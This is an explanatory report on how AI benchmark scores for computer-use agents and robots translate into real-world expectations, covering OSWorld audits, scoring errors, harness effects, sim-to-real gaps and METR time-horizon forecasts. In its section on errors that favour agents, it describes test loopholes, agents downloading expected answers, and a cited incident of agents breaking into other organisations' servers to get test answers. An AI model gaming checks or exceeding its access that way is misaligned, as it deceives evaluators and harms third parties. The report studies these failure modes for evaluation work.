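# What AI benchmark results say about general computer use and robots

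## How a test score becomes an expectation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Researchers usually tested earlier language models with standalone questions that each had a single answer. Many newer benchmarks require a system to complete a task, such as editing a spreadsheet, solving a puzzle game or moving a cup with a simulated robot arm. Some test computer use, which means operating ordinary software through a screen, mouse, keyboard or terminal (a window for typed commands) to carry out a request. Others test embodied AI, which senses and acts through a physical body such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a car.

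Few people care about the test tasks for their own sake. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was valuable because it stood in for real applications, which go far beyond its categories. Leaderboard rankings now influence what organisations buy and what regulators look at, as Zhu observes in *One Capability or Many?* (2026).

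### One computer task and one robot task

OSWorld, which the research group Epoch AI has reviewed, is a widely used benchmark of computer tasks. In one task, an AI model is instructed to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation that is open on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). The model works through a harness, which is software that shows it the screen, carries out the clicks and keystrokes it writes as short commands, and then shows it the screen again. An AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal and receives the result of each is called an agent. When the agent stops, a checking program inspects the machine. The agent passes if the right slides are there, whatever steps it took.

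Tests score an agent on the outcome of its work, not on what the agent reports. In a flight-booking example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent may report success, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also points out that a test of "an agent" tests the model and harness together. The harness can make a real difference to what the model can do. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its model a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard, on a test where the main official baselines typically use only the graphical interface. Companies that sell AI products often use different instructions, harnesses and amounts of computation from those in the tests, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists as one of the limits of its own capability scores.

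One robot task in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is putting a moka pot, a stovetop coffee maker, on a stove. In robotics, a policy is the trained program that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a function π: O → A, from observations to actions. In the moka pot task, the observations are camera images and the actions are movements of the arm and gripper. A vision-language-action model does the whole conversion with one neural network, which developers build on a model already trained on images and text.

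Judging the result is harder than checking a slide deck. The pot may leave the counter without reaching the burner, or reach the burner and tip over. In a simulator, a check can read the pot's position from the program's memory, but with a physical robot, a person or another AI model often has to judge from camera images. Li and colleagues cite a trial of thirteen AI judges of robot manipulation in which the best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

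A test score may also include credit for unfinished work. Strict completion is the share of tasks in which a system passes every check, while the partial score is the average share of checks passed per task. Suppose the coffee task has four checks (reach the pot, grasp it, lift it, set it on the burner) and the robot drops the pot at the last stage every time. Its partial score is 75% and its strict completion is zero. The partial score helps developers find the stage that fails, but people who want the robot to make coffee need to know its strict completion.

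Papers use different names for the strict and partial scores, which can mislead readers. *LongHorizon-Harness* calls them binary and partial accuracy. Yang and colleagues call the strict score "completion rate" and the average share of sub-tasks completed "task success", so a robot could have a high "task success" without ever finishing a task.

A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a related criterion, excluding benchmarks when the normalised gap between the best model and the median model fell below 0.05. This removed four of their 56. Zhu cites a count in which nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be. Saturation is good evidence that systems can do the tasks in the set. For OSWorld, according to Epoch AI, those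 are simple, realistic jobs in common open-source programs, such as adding page numbers to a document.

### Four steps from score to expectation

Anyone who treats a score as a forecast makes up to four inferences, often in a single sentence. Each inference needs its own assumptions, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues for benchmarks in general.

1. The score reflects the skill that the test names. The argument for this is that a good checker inspects the result itself. It fails if the model trained on the test's answers, or found a way to pass that does not use the skill.
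2. The skill holds on longer and messier work of the same kind. Long jobs consist of short ones, so a system that can do the pieces should manage the whole, provided that it keeps track of the goal and notices its own mistakes.
3. The skill carries over to another domain, which researchers call transfer. The hope is that planning, or understanding pictures and instructions, is useful in a game, a spreadsheet and a kitchen alike.
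4. The system is reliable and cheap enough to use. A machine that can do a job on a good day may still cost more to supervise than it saves.

The human testers in the original OSWorld study completed 72% of the desktop tasks in the benchmark. If an agent completed 80%, someone might claim that it had scored above the human level and that desktop work was therefore solved.

The speaker first assumes that both numbers measure skill at operating software. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. The checker had rejected an acceptable result in 16 cases, and the task itself was broken in the other 7. These errors make agents look worse than they are. The sample included no recorded successes, so it can't be used to estimate how often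 agents passed undeservedly, which would make them look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that the human score came from college students, and suspects that their failures came from a mixture of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks.

The phrase "desktop work" introduces the assumption about task length. The median task took those testers about two minutes, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor benchmark, describes the tasks in earlier tests as mostly short and narrow. Sager, Meyer and colleagues reviewed 87 agents and 33 datasets in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*. They also identified low task complexity in benchmarks as a research gap, along with a mismatch between research and practical conditions. Their literature search ended in 2024, and the newer benchmarks are partly a response to this complaint.

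The phrase also covers operating systems and programs that the test leaves out. A model would have to transfer its skills to this similar software, and Epoch AI doubts that this is a serious obstacle. A listener who concludes that household robots must soon follow is assuming that skills also transfer to a much less similar task.

Finally, "solved" suggests that an employer could depend on the agent. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate per attempt has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row, if the attempts are independent. The score also leaves out price and speed. The claim might still turn out to be true, but a score of 80% against 72% supports little more than its opening clause.

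### Construct validity and predictive validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, and predictive validity for the degree to which its score predicts later performance elsewhere. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat successful prediction as one sign of construct validity among several, but a test can have one without the other. For example, a vocabulary test might predict history grades rather well without measuring any knowledge of history.

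Bean and colleagues note that some mathematics benchmarks reuse questions from an exam that forbids calculators. The examiners picked numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result on those questions would not predict performance on larger numbers. Benchmark papers often don't check for this kind of problem. The team's 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the papers presented evidence for construct validity, meaning that the test measures what it is meant to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. The review covers papers up to 2024, so it doesn't include the latest agent benchmarks.

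Desai and colleagues used scores from 53 models to test whether benchmarks measure the skills they are named for. If reasoning and knowledge are separate skills, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Often they did not. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), the scoring format mattered more than the named concept. In a regression on how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models, a shared format had a weight of 0.275 and a shared concept 0.138. All of these tests were single-turn, so the finding is only a warning for agent benchmarks.

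A wrong label may not matter to a buyer if models that do well at one thing do well at everything. Zhu provides the best evidence that they do. Across 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study, the average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 means an identical order. A single common factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Judging by these figures, a model's score on one digital test is a fair guide to its standing on another, but none of the twelve tests involved a robot. Some of the agreement arises because newer models tend to beat older ones on every test; release date accounted for about half of the variation in the common factor.

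*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether 23 models' scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense helped to predict their results on eight other tasks, after allowing for model size and general ability. The gains in prediction were strongest and most consistent for reasoning about false beliefs and following the physical consequences of actions. The benchmarks predicted results on sarcasm poorly. Removing or rewording faulty benchmark questions did not substantially improve the predictions.

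The eight tasks were also written tests, some with only a few dozen questions, and the researchers collected both sets of scores in the same study. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses "criterion validity" to mean agreement between a score and an outside measure, and divides it into concurrent and predictive kinds. Gevers and Daelemans measured something closer to concurrent validity, and a forecast about an office next year requires a larger extrapolation.

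### Rank agreement and level agreement

A forecast can also put systems in the right order but be badly wrong about their success rates. Two tests have rank agreement when they put systems in the same order, and level agreement when they give the same success rate for each system. In a clear example of the difference, *SimFoundry* (2026) tested three robot policies on a task called "Store Marker", both on physical robots and in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and the objects would move.

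| Policy | Success on physical robots | Success in simulation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| π0 | 48% | 4% | 44 points |
| GR00T N1.6 | 32% | 0% | 32 points |

The order is the same in both columns, and the correlation between them is 0.915, but the simulated success rates are too low by 39 points on average. A laboratory could have used the simulator to pick the best of the three, but a factory manager could not have used it to predict how often each would fail. The manager would have concluded that GR00T N1.6 was useless, when it actually succeeded about a third of the time.

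*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports agreement on ranking and agreement on success rates separately for a pair of policies across nine combinations of scene and task. The simulator ranked the better policy higher in eight of the nine, but its success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. In the ninth, the physical robot succeeded 40% of the time with the first policy and 35% with the second, while the simulated rates were 37.5% and 73.75%. The simulator was within 2.5 points on the first policy but got the order wrong because it overestimated the second by almost 39 points. The real difference of five points is also small enough that more trials on the robot might have reversed it.

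### Moravec's paradox

A machine can master something hard for humans and still struggle with what humans find easy, although people tend to assume that the second ability will soon follow the first. In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) described how researchers in the early 1970s attached cameras and arms to computers whose reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec concluded that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting", and he attributed this to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the human brain are efficiently organised for it, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old and people are not very good at it. He nevertheless expected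 computer hardware to match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years.

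## What computer-use tests measure

A high score on OSWorld is useful for forecasting only if it reflects skill at operating software. OSWorld is a good benchmark for testing whether scores reflect this skill, because several groups of researchers have examined its tasks, its checking scripts and the records of past attempts.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 369 computer tasks. Each has a file that sets up the virtual machine, a written instruction, and a script that afterwards compares the relevant files or settings with the result the authors specified. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and sometimes fail to load, so most evaluations use the other 361. About 8% of the tasks ask for something the program can't do, and the agent passes these by declaring them infeasible.

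In the original study, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, and the human testers completed 72.36%. The models struggled mainly to find the right place on the screen and to work out how the programs operated. In July 2025 the team released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, with results for agents it had tested under the same settings. The first row below is the original result, and the others come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official figures. A step is one round of looking at the screen and acting.

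| Date | Model | Step limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 15 | 12.2% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 86.0% |

The higher step limits explain only part of the rise. With 15 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored 42.9%, three and a half times GPT-4's score.

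The highest score on the leaderboard is 90.2%, from Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which could run code as well as use the mouse and keyboard. In September 2026, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues measured 91.6% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in *cua-speedrun*. They used 50 selected tasks and gave credit for partly finished work, so this figure can't be compared directly with the others. At its lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 90.8% with partial credit and 87.2% when only fully completed tasks counted.

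OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 75.0% in March 2026. Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop*, an article in the Italian trade press, took this to mean that a machine had become more reliable than an expert operator. But the human testers were students, and Epoch AI suspects that they spent many of their slowest attempts learning unfamiliar programs such as the image editor GIMP. The students also worked on the 2024 version of the tasks, while the agents took the 2025 revision, which, according to Digitalic, corrected more than 300 problems in the instructions and scripts. Nobody knows what the students would have scored on the revised tasks.

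### What the tasks require

Epoch AI audited the benchmark by hand when the top scores were near 70%. One researcher classified every task, a second gave an opinion on a random sample, and most of the published percentages account for how often the two agreed.

Most tasks need fewer than ten actions, and the median is six. Epoch AI took its action counts from *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), which gives an efficient human route through each of the 369 tasks. A typical task is to fill the background of an open picture with green. Only 5% need more than 50 actions. One of these, marking multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104.

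Many tasks require little use of the graphical interface, meaning windows, menus and buttons. An agent can complete about 15% of the tasks by typing commands in a terminal. In another 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands or a short program. One task is to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but a model can edit the file with a few lines of Python, and the checking script will accept the result. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install spreadsheet-editing software when its harness supplied no tool for running code.

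When an agent fills in spreadsheet cells by writing code, its score partly measures programming. The score is then weaker evidence of how the agent would handle a program that it can operate only through the screen, though an employer who only wants the cells filled has no reason to object to the use of code.

Some tasks also test whether the agent can guess what an unclear instruction means. One asks the agent to align the first text box on a slide to the right, without making clear whether to move the box or the words inside it. The two reviewers disagreed about whether this ambiguity invalidated the task. Office workers get vague instructions too, so the difficulty is realistic, but an agent that knows the software perfectly could still fail.

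The test has also changed. The July 2025 revision altered most of the instructions, and by the time of the audit the team had changed about 10% of them again. If a correction makes an impossible task possible, the same agent will score higher without having improved. About 10% of the tasks also rely on live information from the internet. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor. Its script checks for particular elements in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. Aggarwal and colleagues applied a stricter rule and removed 74 of the 369 tasks because they might depend on a live public service.

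Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, which it considers a normal rate for an AI benchmark. In one faulty task, the agent has to calculate a median price from a table. The stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27, so an agent that calculates the median correctly fails the task.

### A correct result marked wrong

Another faulty task asks the agent to show the cars available for pickup at Boston's Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, sorted by number of seats. A rental website is already open. Suppose the agent enters the airport and the two dates, chooses 10 a.m. for both pickup and return, runs the search and sorts the results. The largest cars are now at the top of the list, and a person who had made this request would be satisfied.

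The checking script also requires a time of noon on both dates, but the instruction doesn't include a time. The script records a failure, and the agent gets no more credit than if it had searched in the wrong city. A second agent that happened to choose noon would pass without being any better at using the website. Adding the time to the instruction or removing it from the script would fix the task.

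### An audit of 150 recorded failures

To find such mistakes, Dong and colleagues had two AI models from different companies independently read the record of each of the 150 failures, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed the 74 attempts on which the models' verdicts differed and 30 on which they matched. The human verdict was final for these attempts, with a majority vote if the two groups differed.

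| Benchmark | Kind of task | Failures examined | Correct result rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Websites hosted for the test | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | Web tasks that depend on images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Questions about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

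Overall, 15.3% of verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. The samples for individual benchmarks are too small for precise comparisons, but the kinds of error differ in ways that make sense. WebArena's scripts compare text and rejected acceptable answers that did not match. AssistantBench agents used the live web, where they encountered dead search engines and tests designed to keep out bots. One OSWorld task was about the battery of a virtual machine that had none. WorkArena's scripts read specific database fields, which probably leaves less room for an unexpected but correct result.

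Even careful reviewers found some of the verdicts hard to settle. On the 104 attempts that people reviewed, the four judges' error rates ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Without the screenshots, one AI judge found 8 wrongly rejected results instead of 14.

In 36 of the 122 genuine failures, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked an "ALL RESULTS" button 27 times while the page continued to show no results. Only nine failures happened because the agent selected the wrong place or control on the screen, which had been one of the main problems in 2024.

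The correction to an agent's score depends on how many tasks it fails. If an agent scores 60% on OSWorld, 17.5% of its failures are wrong verdicts, as in the audit, and none of its passes are wrong, its true success rate is 60 + 0.175 × 40, or 67%. The same calculation raises a score of 86% to 88.5%, but it assumes a constant error rate, which is doubtful at high scores. A better agent makes fewer mistakes of its own but still fails the broken tasks, so wrong verdicts should make up a growing share of its failures. In five runs by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra completed 42 of the 50 tasks every time and six of them never. Some of those six may be too hard for the model, and others may be impossible to pass. A lead of two or three points between the best agents is weak evidence that the leader is better at using a computer.

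### Step limits, harnesses and access to code

The same model can score very differently on the same tasks depending on how many steps it is allowed. Yutori lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Extra steps help an agent that can recover from its mistakes, but only up to a point. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.8% with 50 steps and 35.6% with 100.

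The harness can matter even more. OpenAI's o3 model scored 23.0% by itself with 100 steps, and 56.0% inside a harness called Agent S2.5. Such harnesses divide the work, often by having one model plan and another find where to click. Some also make several attempts. Agent S3 with GPT-5 scored 62.6% when it tried each task once, and 69.9% when it made ten attempts and chose one of them. This approach is reasonable for editing a document, where the other nine copies can be discarded, but poorly suited to sending an email or paying an invoice, where each attempt could take effect.

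Claude Sonnet 4.6 has at least three published scores. It scored 72.1% in the official run, while The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists it at 78.4%. It reached 81.5% in a harness from the company Pointer that also let it run code. Running code probably contributed to that score, but the harness differs in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code. Other kinds of test show similar gaps. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that set of puzzle games with a neutral harness.

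No harness is best in all conditions. Aggarwal and colleagues ran the small model GPT-5.6 Luna both directly and through OpenAI's Codex harness. Codex raised the score from 61.8% to 75.6% at low reasoning effort, but at medium effort it lowered the score from 75.6% to 67.6% and made the agent slower. A buyer who installs a model with a different harness or a lower step limit can't assume the published score will hold.

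### Unfamiliar programs, live websites and users' own tasks

Developers can tune an agent to a well-known set of tasks, so it is useful to test agents on different ones. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) covers 31 programs instead of OSWorld's 13 and uses versions of Linux with different desktops. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% there, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The new tasks are also longer, averaging nine subgoals that the agent must complete in order, and an AI judge rather than a script decides whether it has done so. The drop of about eight points therefore has several possible causes, but it is small enough to suggest that OSWorld mostly measures a general skill with desktop software.

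Early scores on web tasks were less reliable. Online-Mind2Web, which Xue, Qi and colleagues introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, according to HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?*. Aggarwal and colleagues summarise the study as showing that evaluation problems had inflated web agents' reported success rates. That finding applies to the agents and scoring methods of the time. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and Dong and colleagues describe newer benchmarks in which a judge grades the whole record of an attempt against a list of requirements. The judges can also be wrong, so researchers have to test them against human verdicts.

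*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let users choose the tasks. Each user set up a Windows or Linux desktop, wrote a request, watched recordings of two anonymous agents attempting it on identical machines, and voted for the better one. The user also marked whether each agent had done the task correctly. After filtering, the researchers had 2,201 votes from 1,058 people, most of them paid participants, on twelve agents. Users judged the two leading agents, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correct about 52% of the time.

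The arena's ranking differed from OSWorld's. CoAct-1, an agent that writes code as well as clicking, scored about 60% on OSWorld-Verified, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41% to 44%. In the arena, users judged CoAct-1 correct in 41.8% of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52.0%. CoAct-1 had only 110 votes, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers found that agents with extra tools often chose the wrong tool, or used it badly, on requests that did not resemble the scripted tests, which could explain the gap. This is some evidence that access to code helps more on OSWorld than with ordinary users' requests.

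The votes also reflect things that OSWorld doesn't score. Correctness influenced users' preferences most, but users also liked agents that recovered from errors and asked sensible questions. Some of the models ran in a basic harness, which may have limited GPT-5's performance. It was judged correct in 34.3% of its attempts. All twelve agents date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates are out of date, but the disagreement between the two rankings is a more lasting result.

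### Speed and cost

In 2025, Abhyankar and colleagues timed Agent S2, then a leading open-source agent, on 37 OSWorld tasks. It took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a change they thought should take a typical user less than 30 seconds. The agent spent between 75% and 94% of its time waiting for language models to plan the next step and review the last one. Each request to a model included the task's history, so late steps could take three times as long as early ones. The best agents on OSWorld also took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

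By September 2026 this had changed. Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra took an average of about 90 seconds per task at its lowest reasoning setting, compared with the students' median of about two minutes. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that the model often fills in forms and works through spreadsheets at "superhuman speed". That is plausible if the comparison is with those students, but people who know the software well would be harder to beat. In OpenAI's simulations of the much longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, the model took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 for the company's previous model.

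Cost varies more than speed among the best agents. Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both reached 91.6% in the September tests at about 127 seconds per task, but Astra cost $0.71 per task and Gemini cost $0.11.

More reasoning can save time. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of an older model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, from low to medium, its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6% and its average time fell from 492 to 268 seconds. At the low setting, it wasted many steps repeating actions that did not work.

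### Which errors overstate ability

Like strict scripts, wrong stored answers and broken tasks, faults in the software that carries out agents' actions make agents look worse than they are. Aggarwal and colleagues tested one widely used setup with 94 kinds of input and found that 11 went wrong. When an agent typed "<", the machine received ">", and accented letters disappeared. A harness for Gemini scrolled up when the model output a command to scroll down. Such faults can go unnoticed in a failure rate, because the final state of the machine doesn't show whether the agent or the software caused the failure.

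Other errors favour the agent. In one OSWorld task, the agent must zoom out a little on a spreadsheet because its cells are too big. Epoch AI found that the script checks only whether the zoom level is below its initial 260%, so an agent that reduces it to an unreadable 10% passes. An agent could also find the benchmark's files online and download the expected result, although Epoch AI knew of no case in which one had. This risk grows as agents become more capable, and *OSWorld-Pro* cites a security incident at OpenAI as evidence that strong agents can break into other organisations' servers to obtain test answers.

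Dong and colleagues examined only recorded failures, and nobody has yet measured how often OSWorld passes an agent that should have failed, so the two kinds of error can't be compared directly. There is still some reason to expect more wrong failures than wrong passes among agents that are trying to do the task, because an agent can fail the car-rental task while behaving sensibly but has to do something odd to benefit from the zoom script.

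The 86% figure is therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate how often the best agents can complete short, clearly described jobs in common desktop programs. It overstates their skill with the graphical interface alone, because agents can bypass much of the interface in nearly half of the tasks. The claim that agents have overtaken people is weaker still, because it relies on students who worked with unfamiliar programs and an older, more error-prone set of tasks.

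## From short tasks to whole jobs

An agent that completes 86% of OSWorld's tasks can do most tasks of the kind that took the student testers about two minutes. Employers mostly pay for longer work, such as processing a month of expense claims or preparing a report. Using the score to forecast how well an agent will do that work assumes that its skill carries over to longer jobs.

The crudest way to predict success on long jobs from a short-task score is to multiply. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. If a 96-minute job were a chain of 48 two-minute tasks, and the agent had an independent 83.5% chance of completing each, it would finish about one job in 6,000 (0.835⁴⁸). It actually finished one in five on a test with a median length of about 96 minutes. The calculation leaves out that agents sometimes notice and correct mistakes, and that their failures cluster on particular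 tasks instead of occurring at random every two minutes. A realistic forecast needs a success rate that falls more slowly as jobs get longer.

### The time-horizon model

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a curve of this kind. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. Its researchers time people on tasks of many lengths, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a logistic curve to the results:

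P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. On METR's software tasks the average slope was roughly 0.6, so each doubling multiplied those odds by about 1.8.

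With that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misreadings of the term. A horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were skilled but new to the project, like freelance contractors, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do what an employee who knows the job does in a day. The tasks were also self-contained, and a program could score the results. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

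A model with a 50% success rate can still succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is more useful to an employer than even odds on every task, because the employer can learn which jobs to hand over.

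### Time horizons outside software

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the model to nine existing benchmarks. Where the researchers had results for separate tasks or difficulty levels, they estimated both the horizon and the slope. For OSWorld they had only overall scores, so they assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce each score. They took the task lengths from human demonstrations and increased them to allow for the tasks that people failed.

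| Field | Time horizon of the best models | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld and WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driving system | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months |

Computer use was therefore about two years behind, but improving at a similar pace. One possible reason for the gap was that agents clicked in the wrong place. OSWorld attributed 75% of the failures it examined to this. METR doubted that misclicks explained the equally short horizons on WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure.

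OSWorld was the only benchmark of its kind in the comparison, and the researchers did not know whether a field with such short horizons would catch up or stagnate. Later scores suggest that the horizon kept growing. If every OSWorld task took two minutes, Claude Sonnet 4's 43.9% in July 2025 would correspond to a horizon of 1.5 minutes and Claude Fable 5's 86.0% in August 2026 to 16 minutes, which means the horizon would have doubled about every four months. However, Fable 5 had twice as many steps as Sonnet 4. The method also becomes inaccurate when the horizon is far from the typical length of the tasks, so a test made mostly of two-minute tasks provides little evidence about 16-minute ones.

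For some kinds of work, a task's length does not predict its difficulty well. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% when the videos lasted 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps of reasoning than one about a short video. On a benchmark of freelance programming, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it.

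METR expects real work to be harder than benchmarks, because developers can easily run and score benchmark tasks, which lets them train models to do those tasks. The comparison also omits most of the economy. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and their main skills hardly appear in any of the nine benchmarks.

### A test made of longer jobs

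OSWorld 2.0 tests agents directly on longer jobs. The median time a skilled person needs for one of its 108 tasks is about 1.6 hours, 48 times the median for the original benchmark. In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim through an old reimbursement website. It has to read the company's guidelines, find receipts in an email account, match them to charges at a bank, and recover the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email can arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

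The builders trained a small group of people, who designed about 90% of the final tasks. The group learned the software from tutorials and documentation, and drew on online discussions and their own work. The builders also tried interviewing practitioners, which produced good ideas but was expensive. They tried using a language model as well, but the tasks it proposed tended to string unrelated operations together. Most of the tasks are therefore informed reconstructions of professional work, not jobs taken from a company's files.

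To keep the tasks repeatable, the builders host their own versions of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. A simulated user answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts. At the end of each task, a program runs an average of 27 checks on the state of the machine. An AI judge scores matters such as whether an email is appropriate, which make up 11.5% of the total score.

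Two people independently completed each task to confirm that it was possible, and then several AI agents attempted it. The builders also looked for ways an agent could get credit without doing the task correctly. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route, a scoring script that checks only the stops would also accept a driving route. This is more checking than the original benchmark received, though some errors probably remain.

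These are the main results, with a limit of 500 steps and each model at its highest level of reasoning:

| Model | Strict completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | about $22 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | about $7 |

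The first three models could take several actions in one step, while Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi 2.6 took one at a time. When limited to one action per step, Opus 4.8 completed 18.5%.

Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks, which contributed 20.6 points to its partial score, so it must have averaged about 43% on the other 79.4%. That partial progress gives researchers studying agents a lot to build on, but someone who wanted an expense claim filed would still have to find out which parts were missing.

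GPT-5.5 passed slightly more checks than Opus 4.7 but finished fewer tasks. Opus 4.8 scored five points higher than GPT-5.5 on partial score and nearly eight points higher on strict completion, but it wrote about six times as much text per task to pass those extra checks.

### Predicting the long score from the short one

With the time-horizon model, we can check whether a score of 20.6% should have been surprising. The calculation below is only an illustration, and it assumes that every task in each benchmark has the median length.

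1. On two-minute tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 83.5% of the time, so its odds of success were 0.835 / 0.165, or about 5.1 to 1. The natural logarithm of 5.1 is 1.62.
2. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon is 1.62 / 0.6 = 2.7 doublings above two minutes, which is about 13 minutes.
3. A 96-minute task is 2.9 doublings longer than 13 minutes, and 0.6 × 2.9 is about 1.73. The predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.73), or about 15%.

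The observed 20.6% is fairly close to this estimate, so someone who knew only the original score and METR's slope could have predicted that the same agent would fail most of the longer jobs.

The close match is partly luck, because the prediction depends heavily on the slope, which METR measured on software tasks rather than computer use. With a slope of 0.4, the prediction would be 35%, and with 0.8 it would be about 5%. The human times are also uncertain. If a skilled user needed only one minute where the student testers took two, the prediction would fall to 9%.

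The sum also leaves out every difference between the two benchmarks except task length. OSWorld 2.0 requires an agent to pass about 27 checks for a complete result, and its tasks include missing information and changing circumstances by design. A two-hour job of copying figures from one table to another might be much easier.

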